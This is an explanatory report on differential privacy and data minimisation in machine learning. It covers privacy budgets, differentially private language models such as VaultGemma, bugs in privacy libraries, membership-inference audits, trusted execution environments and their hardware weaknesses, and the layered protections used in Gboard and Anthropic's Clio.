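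| ε | People needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 20,000 |

Making a differential privacy guarantee ten times as strong requires data from ten times as many people to keep a published figure equally accurate. Readers of the figure learn less about each person, but the collector holds ten times as many records, all of which could be stolen.

This problem is mild for one simple figure about a large group. With all 20,000 patients and an ε of 0.1, noise adds an error of 0.05 percentage points, much less than the chance variation in any sample of that size. The pressure to collect more data comes from statistics about small groups, long lists of statistics that share one privacy budget, and above all model training.

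*VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) describes a language model that Google trained entirely with differential privacy. It reports that using more of the privacy budget brings diminishing returns unless the developer also adds data or computing power. Sinha and McKenna advise training a much smaller model with much larger batches than usual. The model used about 518,000 sequences of text in each training step.

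Differential privacy and data minimisation can also conflict over how long data is kept. If the hospital group decides on its statistics in advance, it can publish them and then delete the working data, which Near and Darais count as an advantage of fixed releases. But a tool that answers new questions needs the original records for as long as it runs.

### Where they help each other

Each field that the group drops reduces the noise needed in the counts for the remaining fields. Suppose the group publishes how many patients answer "yes" to each of 60 yes-or-no fields, with a total ε of 1. Each count gets 1/60 of this privacy budget, so its average error is 60 patients. With 12 fields, the average error is 12 patients.

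DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter but clips each patient's gradient to a length of at most C, however many parameters there are. The simplest readmission model has one weight per field and a bias, so it has 61 parameters with all the fields and 13 with 12 of them. The total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so the larger model needs batches about 2.2 times as large to offset it equally well. The group should choose the 12 fields on medical grounds or from public research. If it chooses them by testing which work best on its own patients, the choice reveals something about those patients and has to count against the privacy budget.

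Contribution bounds apply data minimisation to each person by capping how much of their data may enter a computation. If each patient can have up to ten admissions in the data, a count of admissions needs ten times as much noise as it would if each could have only one. Capping admissions at two per patient reduces this to twice as much noise, but the count then misses some admissions. Google's new system for training keyboard models benefits from such a bound because it uses each phone's data in fewer rounds than the old system did. In their 2026 paper, Daly and colleagues report that, for the English model, the old system would have needed a noise multiplier of 9.54 to reach the same guarantee that the new one reached with 5.16.

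A cap on contributions reduces the data the collector holds only if it is applied before the data is sent. If the wards send ten admissions and head office uses only two, the published figure is better protected, but the database still holds all ten.

Using a random sample strengthens the guarantee as well, because someone outside the sample can't affect the result. If the program includes each person with probability q, the guarantee improves from ε to

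ln(1 + q × (e^ε − 1))

With ε = 1 and a 1% sample, the resulting ε is about 0.017. The group could therefore ask roughly 200 patients about falls instead of 20,000 and publish the share with a very strong guarantee, but the share would be less accurate. If about 30% of patients have fallen, a sample of 200 has a typical error of three percentage points before any noise is added. Collecting all 20,000 answers and adding enough noise to reach 0.017 directly gives an average error of 0.3 points. A hospital that can accept an error of three points does not need to collect the other 19,800 answers.

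Sampling improves privacy only against people who don't know who was in the sample, so there is no gain against the staff who drew the 200 names. Google's new system gets no benefit from sampling either, because the operator can see which encrypted uploads each training round uses, though not their contents. Daly and colleagues suggest hiding which uploads are used by shuffling them or having the program fetch more than it uses.

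### Who has to be trusted

The noise protects people only from those who see the data after the noise is added. The three main approaches add it at different points. In central differential privacy, an organisation gathers the true records and adds noise to the results. In distributed differential privacy, each device or hospital adds a small part of the noise, and secure aggregation reveals only the total. In local differential privacy, each person's device adds all the noise needed to protect that person before sending anything.

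Local differential privacy can randomise the answers to a yes-or-no question. At ε = 1, each patient's phone gives the true answer with probability 73% and the opposite answer otherwise. The hospital group never learns whether a given "yes" is true, but it knows the probabilities and can correct the total. The randomisation makes the error much larger, as shown here for a count among all 20,000 patients.

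| Where the noise is added | Who must be trusted | Typical error at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Central | Everyone who can reach the database | 1.4 patients |
| Central, in a trusted execution environment | The hardware and the published program | 1.4 |
| Distributed | The aggregation protocol, and enough participants to add their share | 1.4 or somewhat more |
| Local | The person's own device | 136 |

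In the Apple paper *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023), Talwar, Jina and colleagues note that local methods need little trust but that their accuracy is provably limited. Apple used a local method to find out which emojis are popular, but Near and Darais observe that the results were useful only for the most popular ones.

The distributed version is nearly as accurate as the central one, but its privacy depends on the participants being honest. If the three hospitals each add a third of the noise, B and C can collude and subtract their own noise from the published total, leaving only A's third to protect A's patients. To protect against any two colluding, each hospital has to add the full amount of noise, which triples the variance of the total. With millions of phones, a few dishonest ones make little difference, unless the operator can create fake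 participants.

Most organisations use the central version because it is accurate and simple. Staab and colleagues point out that it assumes everyone who handles the data before the noise is added is trustworthy. Noise in Nottingham's published statistics would not have stopped the staff whom the hospital trust disciplined, because they opened the victims' records directly. Near and Darais write that a breach of the raw data will "completely nullify" the guarantee for that dataset. A central guarantee therefore depends on the access lists and deletion rules around the database.

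Differential privacy and data minimisation can also hinder each other. Model developers like to look at individual records to find errors, which is difficult under differential privacy because it shows only what many records have in common. Cummings and colleagues call exploring data under differential privacy a largely unsolved problem. The hospital group would probably still give its model developer the feature tables, so the developer would have to be on the list of trusted people.

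### What differential privacy does not promise

Differential privacy does not hide facts about groups. If the readmission model shows that patients who live alone are often readmitted, an insurer can apply this to a patient who lives alone, whether or not that patient's file was in the training data. Near and Darais treat such inferences as outside the guarantee, because science would be impossible if studies could not teach us about people in general.

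Differential privacy also gives weaker protection to a secret that appears in several people's records, such as the pay scale reflected in the 300 personnel files. A pure guarantee of ε for one person becomes kε for a group of k people.

Differential privacy also doesn't guarantee fair results. Noise of the same size distorts figures for a small minority far more than for the majority. Common corrections can add further errors. For example, if negative counts are changed to zero, a ward with no cases of a disease will show half a case on average at ε = 1. Across 20 such wards, this adds an average of ten false cases to the total.

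Some tasks can't use differential privacy at all. Cummings and colleagues give the examples of finding outliers and tracing the contacts of an infected person, which require an individual's exact data. The same is true of the readmission model's daily use, since a nurse deciding whether to ring a patient needs a prediction that depends on that patient's own record. For these tasks, the hospital group can only limit which fields the model receives, who sees the prediction and how long it keeps the logs.

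### Can one principle replace the other?

Data minimisation is still necessary with differential privacy. The noise largely prevents readers of the output from using extra data to harm individuals, but the collector's staff, thieves and courts can get at the records directly. Under the GDPR, a field that the purpose doesn't need also remains unnecessary, however much noise is added.

Local differential privacy is the best case for the argument, because the phone randomises each record before sending it. But the limited privacy budget still forces the collector to minimise. If the collector splits a total ε of 1 evenly across 60 yes-or-no questions, each phone can send the true answer to a given question with a probability of only 50.4%, barely better than a coin toss. With six questions, the probability is 54.2%.

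Trusted execution environments strengthen the argument because the operator can't read the records and can publish only noisy results. However, this hardware has known weaknesses, and if an attacker breaks it, the amount of data exposed depends on how many fields the phones uploaded.

The opposite argument is that minimisation makes differential privacy unnecessary, because an organisation that keeps only totals has no personal data left to protect. This is nearly true of the hospital group's weekly table. With fixed wards, a minimum of 10 and a count of new admissions, the group can reasonably publish exact figures, and noise would only make them less accurate.

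The argument fails when the total is detailed enough to contain information about individuals. Talwar and colleagues explain that this is hard to avoid in training because useful gradients have to contain a lot of information about individual examples. For example, the model behind Google's Smart Text Selection could still memorise things about single users despite secure aggregation. The argument also fails when readers choose their own questions or the organisation publishes for years, because minimisation gives no way to calculate how much the releases reveal together.

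So the hospital group does not need noise for its table, but it probably does for a language model trained on discharge letters, because the model's parameters can retain a patient's exact words. It needs data minimisation in both cases.

### Differentially private language models

Until recently, training a language model from the start with differential privacy was practical only for small models. *VaultGemma* (2025), a technical report from Google, describes a billion-parameter model trained this way on 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles. The model's privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

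VaultGemma's privacy guarantee protects sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 750 words, rather than people. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. Sinha and McKenna explain that the model essentially doesn't learn a private fact that appears in only one sequence, but it may learn a fact that appears in many. The training data could also contain the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy separately. Adding an ε of 2 for each copy gives an ε of 14 for a person whose post appears seven times, with a larger δ.

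The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly. Gemma 3 is a Google model of the same size, trained without differential privacy, and GPT-2 is an OpenAI model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
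| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

VaultGemma does about as well as models from five years before it. Part of the gap between the two Google models comes from other differences, such as their training data. The gap is wide on general knowledge, which makes sense because differential privacy suppresses facts that only a few pages mention.

Google ran the usual memorisation test, with 50-token prompts, on about a million passages from the training data and found no memorisation in VaultGemma and some in every ordinary Gemma model. The test covers only one kind of attack, but the formal privacy guarantee doesn't depend on the test. The developers had also filtered certain personal information out of the data first, so noise wasn't the only protection.

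Many developers take the less demanding approach of starting with a model trained on public data without differential privacy and using DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on private data. According to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software library for this, the company has fine-tuned models with several billion parameters in this way. The technical report on VaultGemma warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security, because the guarantee doesn't cover people whose data was in the original training set. This matters most when the "public" data was scraped from the web, which contains a lot of personal information.

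If the public data really is harmless, choosing it well can reduce how much a model needs to learn from private data. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (October 2026) tested a method for picking the best blend of 16 public collections before fine-tuning a 355-million-parameter model on emails from the failed energy company Enron. At ε = 1, the chosen blend lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, by about 13% compared with using all 16 equally. The unit of protection was the user, so the privacy guarantee covered all of a person's emails.

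Perplexity can be misleading, however. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an older open model with six billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same topics. A second model split each generated article into individual claims and checked them against the original. The models trained with differential privacy often had better perplexity than those trained without it, but still made more false claims.

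| Training | Correct claims, articles on AI | Correct claims, articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Without differential privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

The AI articles covered products too new for the original model to know about, so they best show what it learned from fine-tuning. It learned nothing measurable at ε = 8 and very little at ε = 16, even though these are weak privacy guarantees and covered only 512 tokens at a time. Graduate students who checked some of the articles by hand also found more unsupported claims when the model was fine-tuned with differential privacy. The noise spreads probability over more possible next words, so a model that hasn't learned a fact tends to make one up instead of leaving it out. Fine-tuning with differential privacy did not measurably damage what the model already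 knew from its original training.

Results are much better for a narrow task with a huge number of users. Daly and colleagues trained a small English model for Google's phone keyboard. They state the privacy guarantee in zCDP, a measure that adds up more tightly over many training rounds. The zCDP value fell from 0.641 for the model already in use to 0.215 for the new one. At a δ of one in ten billion, those values convert to an ε of about 8.3 and 4.7. In a test with 3.5 million devices in each group, there was no meaningful change in typing speed or in how often people corrected the suggestions.

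| Model | Part trained with differential privacy | Unit of protection | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | All of it | 1,024 tokens | 2 |
| GPT-2 Medium on Enron emails | Fine-tuning | One user | 1 to 5 |
| GPT-J on Wikipedia | Fine-tuning | 512 tokens | 8 and 16 |
| Google's English keyboard model | All training on users' data | One device | About 4.7 |

The keyboard model's ε is higher than VaultGemma's, but its guarantee may well protect a person better. It covers everything a phone contributed, whereas VaultGemma's covers a single sequence, so someone with ten sequences in the training data has a total ε of about 20.

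For the discharge letters, the unit of privacy should be the patient. If the hospital group protected each letter at ε = 1, a patient with 12 letters would have a guarantee of only ε = 12. The group could instead use at most three letters from each patient and clip their combined gradient, so that one ε covers them all. But it has only 20,000 patients, while the keyboard has millions of phones, so a model trained with a strong guarantee would probably learn little from the letters and make up medical details. It might be better to fine-tune only on letters about invented patients, and give the model the real facts of each case when a doctor asks for a draft.

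## Code review, privacy testing and proof of what code ran

Data minimisation and differential privacy both depend on programs that drop fields, cap contributions, add noise and delete files. Faults in these programs are not obvious, so someone has to look for them. For example, if the hospital group's weekly table gets a tenth of the noise it should, the counts still look plausible and are more accurate than before, so nobody complains.

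### What a reviewer looks for

In a code review for privacy, it helps to follow the order in which the data moves.

| Stage | What to check | A fault to look for at the hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| New fields | The change names the purpose that needs each field | A query fetches all 60 fields because that is shorter to write |
| Contribution bounds | The program caps each patient's data before adding anything up | The program caps the ward's total, so one patient can still account for all of it |
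| Noise scale | The noise matches the cap | Someone raises the cap from one admission to four and leaves the noise alone |
| Privacy budget | Every noisy release counts against the budget, including repeats | A job crashes after publishing, runs again and publishes a second noisy table, but the budget records one |
| Debug logs | Error messages leave out patients' values | A failed import prints the whole row |
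| Thresholds | The program compares the noisy count with the threshold | The program compares the true count, so one patient can decide whether a group appears |
| Deletion jobs | The job covers every copy, and someone gets an alert if it fails | The job deletes the training extract but not the feature tables built from it |

A small coding mistake can greatly weaken a privacy guarantee. If the code caps each patient at four admissions but adds only enough noise for one, a claimed ε of 1 is really an ε of 4 for a patient who was admitted four times. That patient's data can then change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 55, instead of 2.7.

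### Data minimisation in phone apps

Some of these faults don't involve noise, and a program can search for them. In *Many a Little Makes a Mickle*, Liao and Xing (2026) scanned 9,875 Android apps, each with at least 10 million downloads, then checked by hand up to 30 of the flagged apps for each kind of practice.

| What the scan looked for | Share of apps flagged | Flagged apps confirmed by hand |
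|---|---|---|
| Backups switched on, with no rules about what to copy | 46.4% | 100% |
| Permissions that the code never uses | 19.8% | 77% |
| Sensitive data written to logs | 7.1% | 93% |
| Requests that may fetch every field instead of the ones needed | 2.2% | 83% |
| Code that clears stored data (a good practice) | 5.7% | 93% |

The study's headline figure is that 76% of the apps showed at least one sign related to data minimisation. This figure seems to include good practices as well as bad ones, so the separate rows are more useful. The scan also timed out on many large apps, and nobody measured how many faults it missed.

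The most common fault in the table comes from something the developer left out, because Android backs up an app's data by default. A reviewer who reads only the changed lines won't see it.

AI coding tools also introduce risky practices. Liao and Xing asked three language models and the coding tool Cursor to write apps from 30 descriptions, and each produced between 46 and 59 such practices, of which 20 to 28 were missing backup rules. When the researchers added their own guidelines to the prompt, the count fell to zero for all four. The researchers also wrote the scan that counted the practices, so the result shows that the tools followed the guidelines, but the apps could still have had other faults.

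### Faults in differential privacy libraries

Engineers who need differential privacy usually use a published library to add the noise, but these libraries have had faults too. Many of the faults concern sensitivity, the most that one person's data can change a result. The noise has to be proportional to sensitivity, so a library that underestimates sensitivity adds too little noise.

Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, examined 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations. Applied to the hospital group's weekly table, their test would work like this:

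1. Run the program on a small invented dataset and store the output of every step that adds noise.
2. Remove one patient and run the program again, but make each noise step return its stored output.
3. Look for anything else that changed. A difference means that the program used patients' data without adding noise.
4. Compare what went into each noise step in the two runs. If the inputs differ by more than the declared sensitivity, the noise is too small.

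In one demonstration, a program doubles a count but sets the noise as if one person could change the result by only 1. When the data goes from three people to four, the program passes 6 and then 8 to the noise step, and the test reports the difference of 2.

| Library | Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Cleaned the data, then calculated with the uncleaned version | One extreme value can change the result by any amount |
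| Diffprivlib (linear regression) | Worked out sensitivity from a field's lower limit and ignored the upper one | Too little noise, or none |
| Synthcity | Noise scale fell to zero at one setting | Exact values come out |
| MOSTLY AI | Charged two noisy calculations to the budget as one | The true ε is twice the reported one |
| Opacus | Used the exact number of training records to set the batch size | The size of a small dataset can leak |

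In most such cases the noise generator works and the mistake is in the code around it, so reviewers should concentrate on that code. They should also check how it handles missing or infinite values. Any comparison with "not a number", the marker that programs use for an undefined value, is false. An instruction to reduce values above 4 to 4 therefore leaves the marker unchanged, and it can spread into the published result. Of the libraries that Cebere and colleagues tested for this, only Google's handled such values correctly every time.

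The test runs quickly enough for developers to repeat it with every change. It found no violations in the parts of OpenDP, TensorFlow Privacy and JAX Privacy that the researchers tried, but it covers only the datasets and code paths that someone thinks to test. Finding a fault also doesn't mean that anyone fixes it. For example, a user had reported a similar problem in Opacus more than two years earlier. Because these faults were in released code, either review missed them or nobody corrected them. The number that review caught before release is unknown, so the results don't show how much careful reading would help the hospital group.

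Older faults came from arithmetic. *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues, 2022) showed that essentially every library underestimated the sensitivity of a sum. Suppose a program stores a total in eight bits, which can hold the numbers 0 to 255 and then start again at 0. If the total is 255 and one more patient adds 1, the stored total becomes 0. Noise meant to hide a change of 1 can't hide this change of 255. Real programs use 32 or 64 bits, but an analyst who can set the permitted range of values can still reach the limit. With about 131,000 records in 64 bits, one record could move the total more than 65,000 times as far as the library assumed. Rounding caused similar errors in decimal numbers.

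In one experiment, Casacuberta and colleagues correctly told which of two datasets a library had used in all but 3 of 20,000 runs. The library's stated ε was 0.5, which should have limited the success rate to about 62%. The datasets were contrived, and an attack on real records would need a system that lets analysts write their own formulas, so the weakness threatened online query tools much more than fixed tables like the hospital group's. Library developers introduced fixes in response. The team found the problem while writing mathematical proofs for OpenDP's code, which is a good argument for that kind of review even though it is slow.

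The noise can also leak information. Computers store decimals with limited precision, so a noise generator can produce only certain values, with gaps between them. After the noise is added, the gaps fall in different places for a true count of 20 than for 19. If the published figure is possible only with a count of 20, the reader knows the count, and the privacy guarantee fails for every finite ε. Ilya Mironov used this flaw to break all four general-purpose libraries he tested.

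According to *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* (2026), Diffprivlib, OpenDP and the secure mode of Opacus have since adopted fixes. Some engineers switched to whole-number noise, but early versions also leaked information, because the time a program took to generate the noise revealed how large the noise was.

A proof can rule out faults that tests miss. Susag and Hsu (2026), in *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit*, give the first automated proof that working code for one of Mironov's repairs, coarse rounding of the noisy result, meets its guarantee in computer arithmetic. The proof covers 16-bit numbers, whereas libraries normally use 32 or 64 bits. Language models may help earlier, when a developer has only a description of an algorithm. *DPrivBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge such descriptions, recommends them for a first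 check but describes verified libraries as essential for systems in use.

### Auditing a model by attacking it

A privacy audit tests the running program instead of reading its code. The auditor trains a model many times, half the time with a chosen record in the data and half without, then uses a membership inference attack to guess which models were trained on the record. The attack's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of models trained on the record that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of models trained without the record that it flags.

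The models that the attack flags are one set of possible outputs, so by the definition of differential privacy TPR can be at most e^ε × FPR + δ. Rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If the attack flags 30% of the models trained with the record and 1% of those trained without it, and δ is tiny, then ε is at least ln(30), or about 3.4. A developer's claim that ε is 1 would therefore be wrong, since at that level an attack with 1% false positives could catch at most about 2.7% of the models trained with the record.

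Both rates come from a limited number of runs, so luck affects them. An attack that flags one model correctly and none by mistake would give an infinite ε, which two more runs might overturn. Auditors therefore put the lowest plausible TPR and the highest plausible FPR into the formula. With measured rates of 30% and 1%, and 95% confidence overall, the results are:

| Models trained with the record, and again without | TPR at least | FPR at most | ε at least |
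|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% | 5.4% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 27% | 1.8% | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 29% | 1.2% | 3.2 |

Even 100 models of each kind would refute the claim of 1, though not by much.

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited published code for a new way of training image classifiers. The stated ε was 0.21, a 30-fold improvement on the previous best. The team trained 100,000 models on a standard set of handwritten digits with one mislabelled image added, and 100,000 without that image. An attack designed to detect whether the image had been used in training flagged 4,922 of the first group and 174 of the second. After allowing for chance, this put ε above 2.79, about 13 times the stated value. The researchers estimated that training 1,000 models, about eight hours' work for one graphics processor, would have been enough to disprove the claim.

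The error occurred because the program divided by the batch size twice, first when it scaled each example's gradient before clipping and again when it set the noise. With 4,096 examples in a batch, this made the noise 4,096 times too small. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes. They suggest checking that the total for a batch of B examples never exceeds B × s, where s is the most that any one example can add. The faulty code failed this check. With the right amount of noise, accuracy fell sharply, so a reviewer who sees unusually good accuracy at a small ε should suspect that the program adds too little noise.

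With so little noise, the true ε was probably far above 2.79. An audit gives only a minimum for ε, and that minimum depends on the attack and the statistics. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) tested a program that clipped gradients after averaging them instead of before. The usual calculation gave a minimum below 10, while a more sensitive one gave a minimum above 35. A weak audit can also miss a fault when the claimed ε is large. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) describes an audit that needs only one training run. It was tested on a program that divided gradients by the batch size too early, and it detected the fault at every claimed ε, while an earlier method did so only when the claimed ε was small.

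Sometimes each line of code is correct but the program doesn't match the privacy proof. The usual guarantee for DP-SGD assumes that the program picks every batch at random. Many programs instead shuffle the records and split them into batches, which is faster, but developers still report the guarantee for random batches. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) audited this shortcut with a claimed ε of 1. The measured ε was at least 3.46 with batches of 100 records but 0.96 with batches of 1,000, so an audit of only the larger size would have found nothing wrong. Shuffling only within parts of the data can leak more, as can forming the batches before shuffling them, which gave a measured ε of 1.00 against a claimed 0.1. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that shuffling is still the preferred method in many large-scale programs.

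Researchers disagree about what a failed attack means. Cummings and colleagues take the more cautious view that we can't infer anything about other attacks from one attack's failure. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues write in their 2025 review, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, that a failed attack can assure programmers, at a chosen level of confidence, that the guarantee holds. This is too generous, because the confidence level allows for luck in the runs but not for a better attack or a more exposed record that the auditor didn't try. The review also concludes that audits of DP-SGD that are precise, need little computation and work on unmodified code are still far off.

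The hospital group's readmission model is small, so the group could train it a thousand times with an invented patient and a thousand times without. That would be impractical for a language model trained on discharge letters, so the group would have to rely on a well-tested library, careful review and the weaker audits that need only one training run.

### How outsiders can check which code ran

Review and audits mostly happen inside an organisation. Users can't tell whether the program that the engineers reviewed is the one that processed their data. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe how Google lets outsiders check this in the system that labels transcripts from people's devices:

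1. Google publishes the source code of the programs that handle the data.
2. Anyone can turn that code into a working program and get a file identical to Google's. Engineers call this a reproducible build. A short fingerprint, calculated from the file, identifies it.
3. Google enters the fingerprints of the ledger, which holds the decryption keys, and of each access policy in a public log.
4. Before uploading anything, the phone confirms that both are in the log and that the running ledger matches its entry, using a fingerprint that the hardware has signed. Engineers call this signed evidence remote attestation.

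The log stops Google from secretly giving one person's phone a different program or policy from everyone else's, because the phone would reject anything that isn't in the log. Google could still publish a harmful program, so the log deters misuse only if outsiders read the entries and the code behind them.

The ledger gives keys only to programs on the policy's list, so the policy also serves as an automatic purpose check. However, it fixes the ε and δ of the release but not how each upload is processed before the totals are computed, because the differential privacy proof holds whatever that processing is. Google could apparently change the question it puts to its language model about each transcript, for example from the topic to the speaker's mood, under the same policy. The published totals would be just as private, but the data would be used for a different purpose. For data minimisation,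 the policy would need to fix the question too.

Google offers less proof for Private AI Compute, which runs its large Gemini models on personal data in the cloud. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that the company publishes each program's fingerprint before the program handles any requests, and that an outside auditor has examined the design. By default, no data may leave the protected servers through logs or monitoring tools, a rule that would suit the hospital group's debug logs. But the phone trusts any server that holds a secret key, which an internal Google service issues after checking the server. As of November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence but had not yet done so.

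Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, gives outsiders more to examine. Apple publishes the server software itself, and the phone sends a request only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Meta also runs language models in TEEs. Cheu and colleagues note that these companies' systems differ in how much outsiders can inspect and how far users must trust the operator.

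Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is correct. If Google's published code had the batch-size mistake that Tramèr and colleagues found, every phone would still accept the code. Because the code is public, people outside the company can look for such mistakes.

### Weaknesses in the hardware

All of this relies on the processor to sign only accurate attestations and keep its keys secret. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed an attack called TEE.fail that extracts those keys. SecurityWeek reports that they placed a device between a server's processor and its memory, recorded the traffic, and used it to obtain keys from the two main server technologies, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, including the ones that sign attestations. Someone with a signing key can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, so a phone would send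 it data. The device costs about $1,000, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) acknowledges that the attack exposed encrypted data. AMD plans no fix, because it doesn't count physical attacks among the threats that SEV-SNP is meant to stop. Both Google systems use SEV-SNP. A remote hacker can't carry out the attack, but the data centre's operator can. Attestation exists so that users don't have to trust the operator, but for now they are also relying on its physical security and staff.

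Attackers can exploit some flaws without physical access. The same timeline lists CacheWarp, a 2023 attack that defeated one of SEV-SNP's protections with software alone. In February 2025, Google found a weakness in how AMD's processors checked updates to their own low-level code. The weakness could have let an attacker install a malicious version.

Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Cheu and colleagues assume that the manufacturer and the operator are independent and don't collude. That is reasonable when Google runs AMD or Intel processors. But Private AI Compute runs its Gemini models on chips that Google designed, with a Google security chip as the basis for attestation, so users who want to check Google have to rely on Google to vouch for the hardware.

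## How the layers are combined in working systems

No single measure protects personal data throughout a machine learning pipeline, so working systems combine several. The table compares the measures at each of the six exposure points. "Totals only" covers secure aggregation and processing in trusted execution environments (TEEs), which both keep individual records from the operator. Removing a field protects it at every point, so the last column covers only data needed for the purpose.

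| Exposure point | Fewer fields | Totals only | Access lists | Deletion | Minimum sizes | Differential privacy | Rests on one measure alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data at collection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Local version only | No |
| Training data after preprocessing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Local version only | No |
| Data in use at collection | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes: access lists |
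| Data in use after preprocessing | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes: access lists |
| Storage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Local version only | No |
| The model, and published statistics | Yes | No | Until release | No | For counts | Yes | A released model does: differential privacy |

Code review has no column because it checks the other measures at every point.

The hospital group's readmission model needs a patient's true record to make a prediction, so only the access list keeps that record from other staff. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can strengthen this protection, but it is still a form of access control, enforced by hardware while the data is in use. If the group published the model, anyone could query it, and only differential privacy would limit what they could learn about the patients in the training data.

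### Gboard, Google's phone keyboard

Gboard suggests words and corrects mistakes with models that learn from what people type. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google protected this data at each stage in June 2023.

| Stage | Who can reach the data | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| What people type | The phone's owner | It stays on the phone |
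| One phone's model update | The server that adds up the updates | The server adds it to the others at once and keeps no log of it |
| The model after each training round | Engineers who work on that use of the model | A separate access list for each use |
| The finished model | Anyone with the keyboard | Differential privacy |

A phone's update can reveal which words a person typed, but the server needs it only long enough to add it to the total. A team separate from Gboard runs the server, which is protected by access lists, code review and a rule that a second person must approve sensitive actions. The server also discards each phone's internet address before adding up the updates.

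Engineers need to see the model after each round to check that training is working. By then it combines updates from hundreds or thousands of phones, and few people have a reason to open it, so an access list is practical. Google sends the finished model to every user's phone, where an access list can't control who examines it, so Google puts its strongest protection on that model.

Google added differential privacy to its language models before secure aggregation because a released model has far more potential attackers than a server already protected by access lists. The training method, DP-FTRL, adds noise in each round but doesn't require the server to pick phones at random, which suits phones because they join only when available.

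The guarantee covers everything one user contributes. At a δ of one in ten billion, the first Gboard model with a formal guarantee, for Spanish in February 2022, had an ε of about 9.5. A later US English model had about 12.3, and its replacement in June 2023 had about 5.1 with no loss of quality. The replacement was the first language model for which Google combined DP-FTRL with secure aggregation. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower ε to changes such as better pretraining on public text and tighter limits on how often each phone takes part.

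Every new use of this training needs a privacy review. Code reviewers then check that the program enforces the minimum number of phones in each total and, where appropriate, uses differential privacy and secure aggregation.

These protections cover different stages, so they do little to make up for one another's failures. In 2023, most models did not yet use secure aggregation. For those models, anyone who got past the server's access controls could have read individual updates, and noise in the finished model would not have prevented this. Users also couldn't check that the controls existed.

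In 2023, TEEs were only a future possibility for Gboard, but Google has since used them to close much of this gap. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, report that Google first deployed its system for calculating statistics inside TEEs in Gboard. In September 2026, Google described a version that also trains keyboard models inside TEEs. A phone can now check which program will read its data, whereas its owner previously had to trust Google's access lists and staff. The finished model still depends on differential privacy, for the same reason as in 2023.

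### Anthropic Insights

Anthropic Insights lets Anthropic study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. It was called Clio when Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described how it works. Each step includes one of four privacy layers:

1. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done. It has instructions to leave out private information.
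2. A program groups conversations with similar answers and drops any group with too few accounts or too few conversations.
3. Claude reads some of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description, again with instructions to leave out private information.
4. Claude reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

Private information here includes anything that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. Tamkin and colleagues relied on tests instead of differential privacy because differential privacy is hard to apply to free text.

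One test used 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages. The system assigned 94% of them to the right one of 20 topics, compared with 5% for random guessing. For invented conversations on harmful topics, it got 84% right. These results show only that the descriptions are accurate. To test privacy, the team ran the system on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions, but nobody in that test was trying to defeat the system. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that private details could get through if the layers tended to fail on the same conversations.

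Anthropic also uses a different version of Clio to find people who break its rules. This version leaves out the minimum group sizes and the final check, because a minimum size would hide the small groups of accounts that investigators are looking for. One investigation found many accounts working together to produce text to manipulate search engines. Anthropic removed them, although no single conversation broke the rules. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, staff can link the results of these safety runs to individual accounts, and only a small number of authorised people can see the results.

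The same conversations get different protection depending on the purpose. That is how data minimisation should work, since catching abuse requires knowing which account is responsible. But in safety work, protection depends mainly on access control, which can fail as it did at the Nottingham hospital, where people with legitimate access misused it. Anthropic has far fewer investigators than the hospital has staff (19,000), so it is much easier to check what they open.

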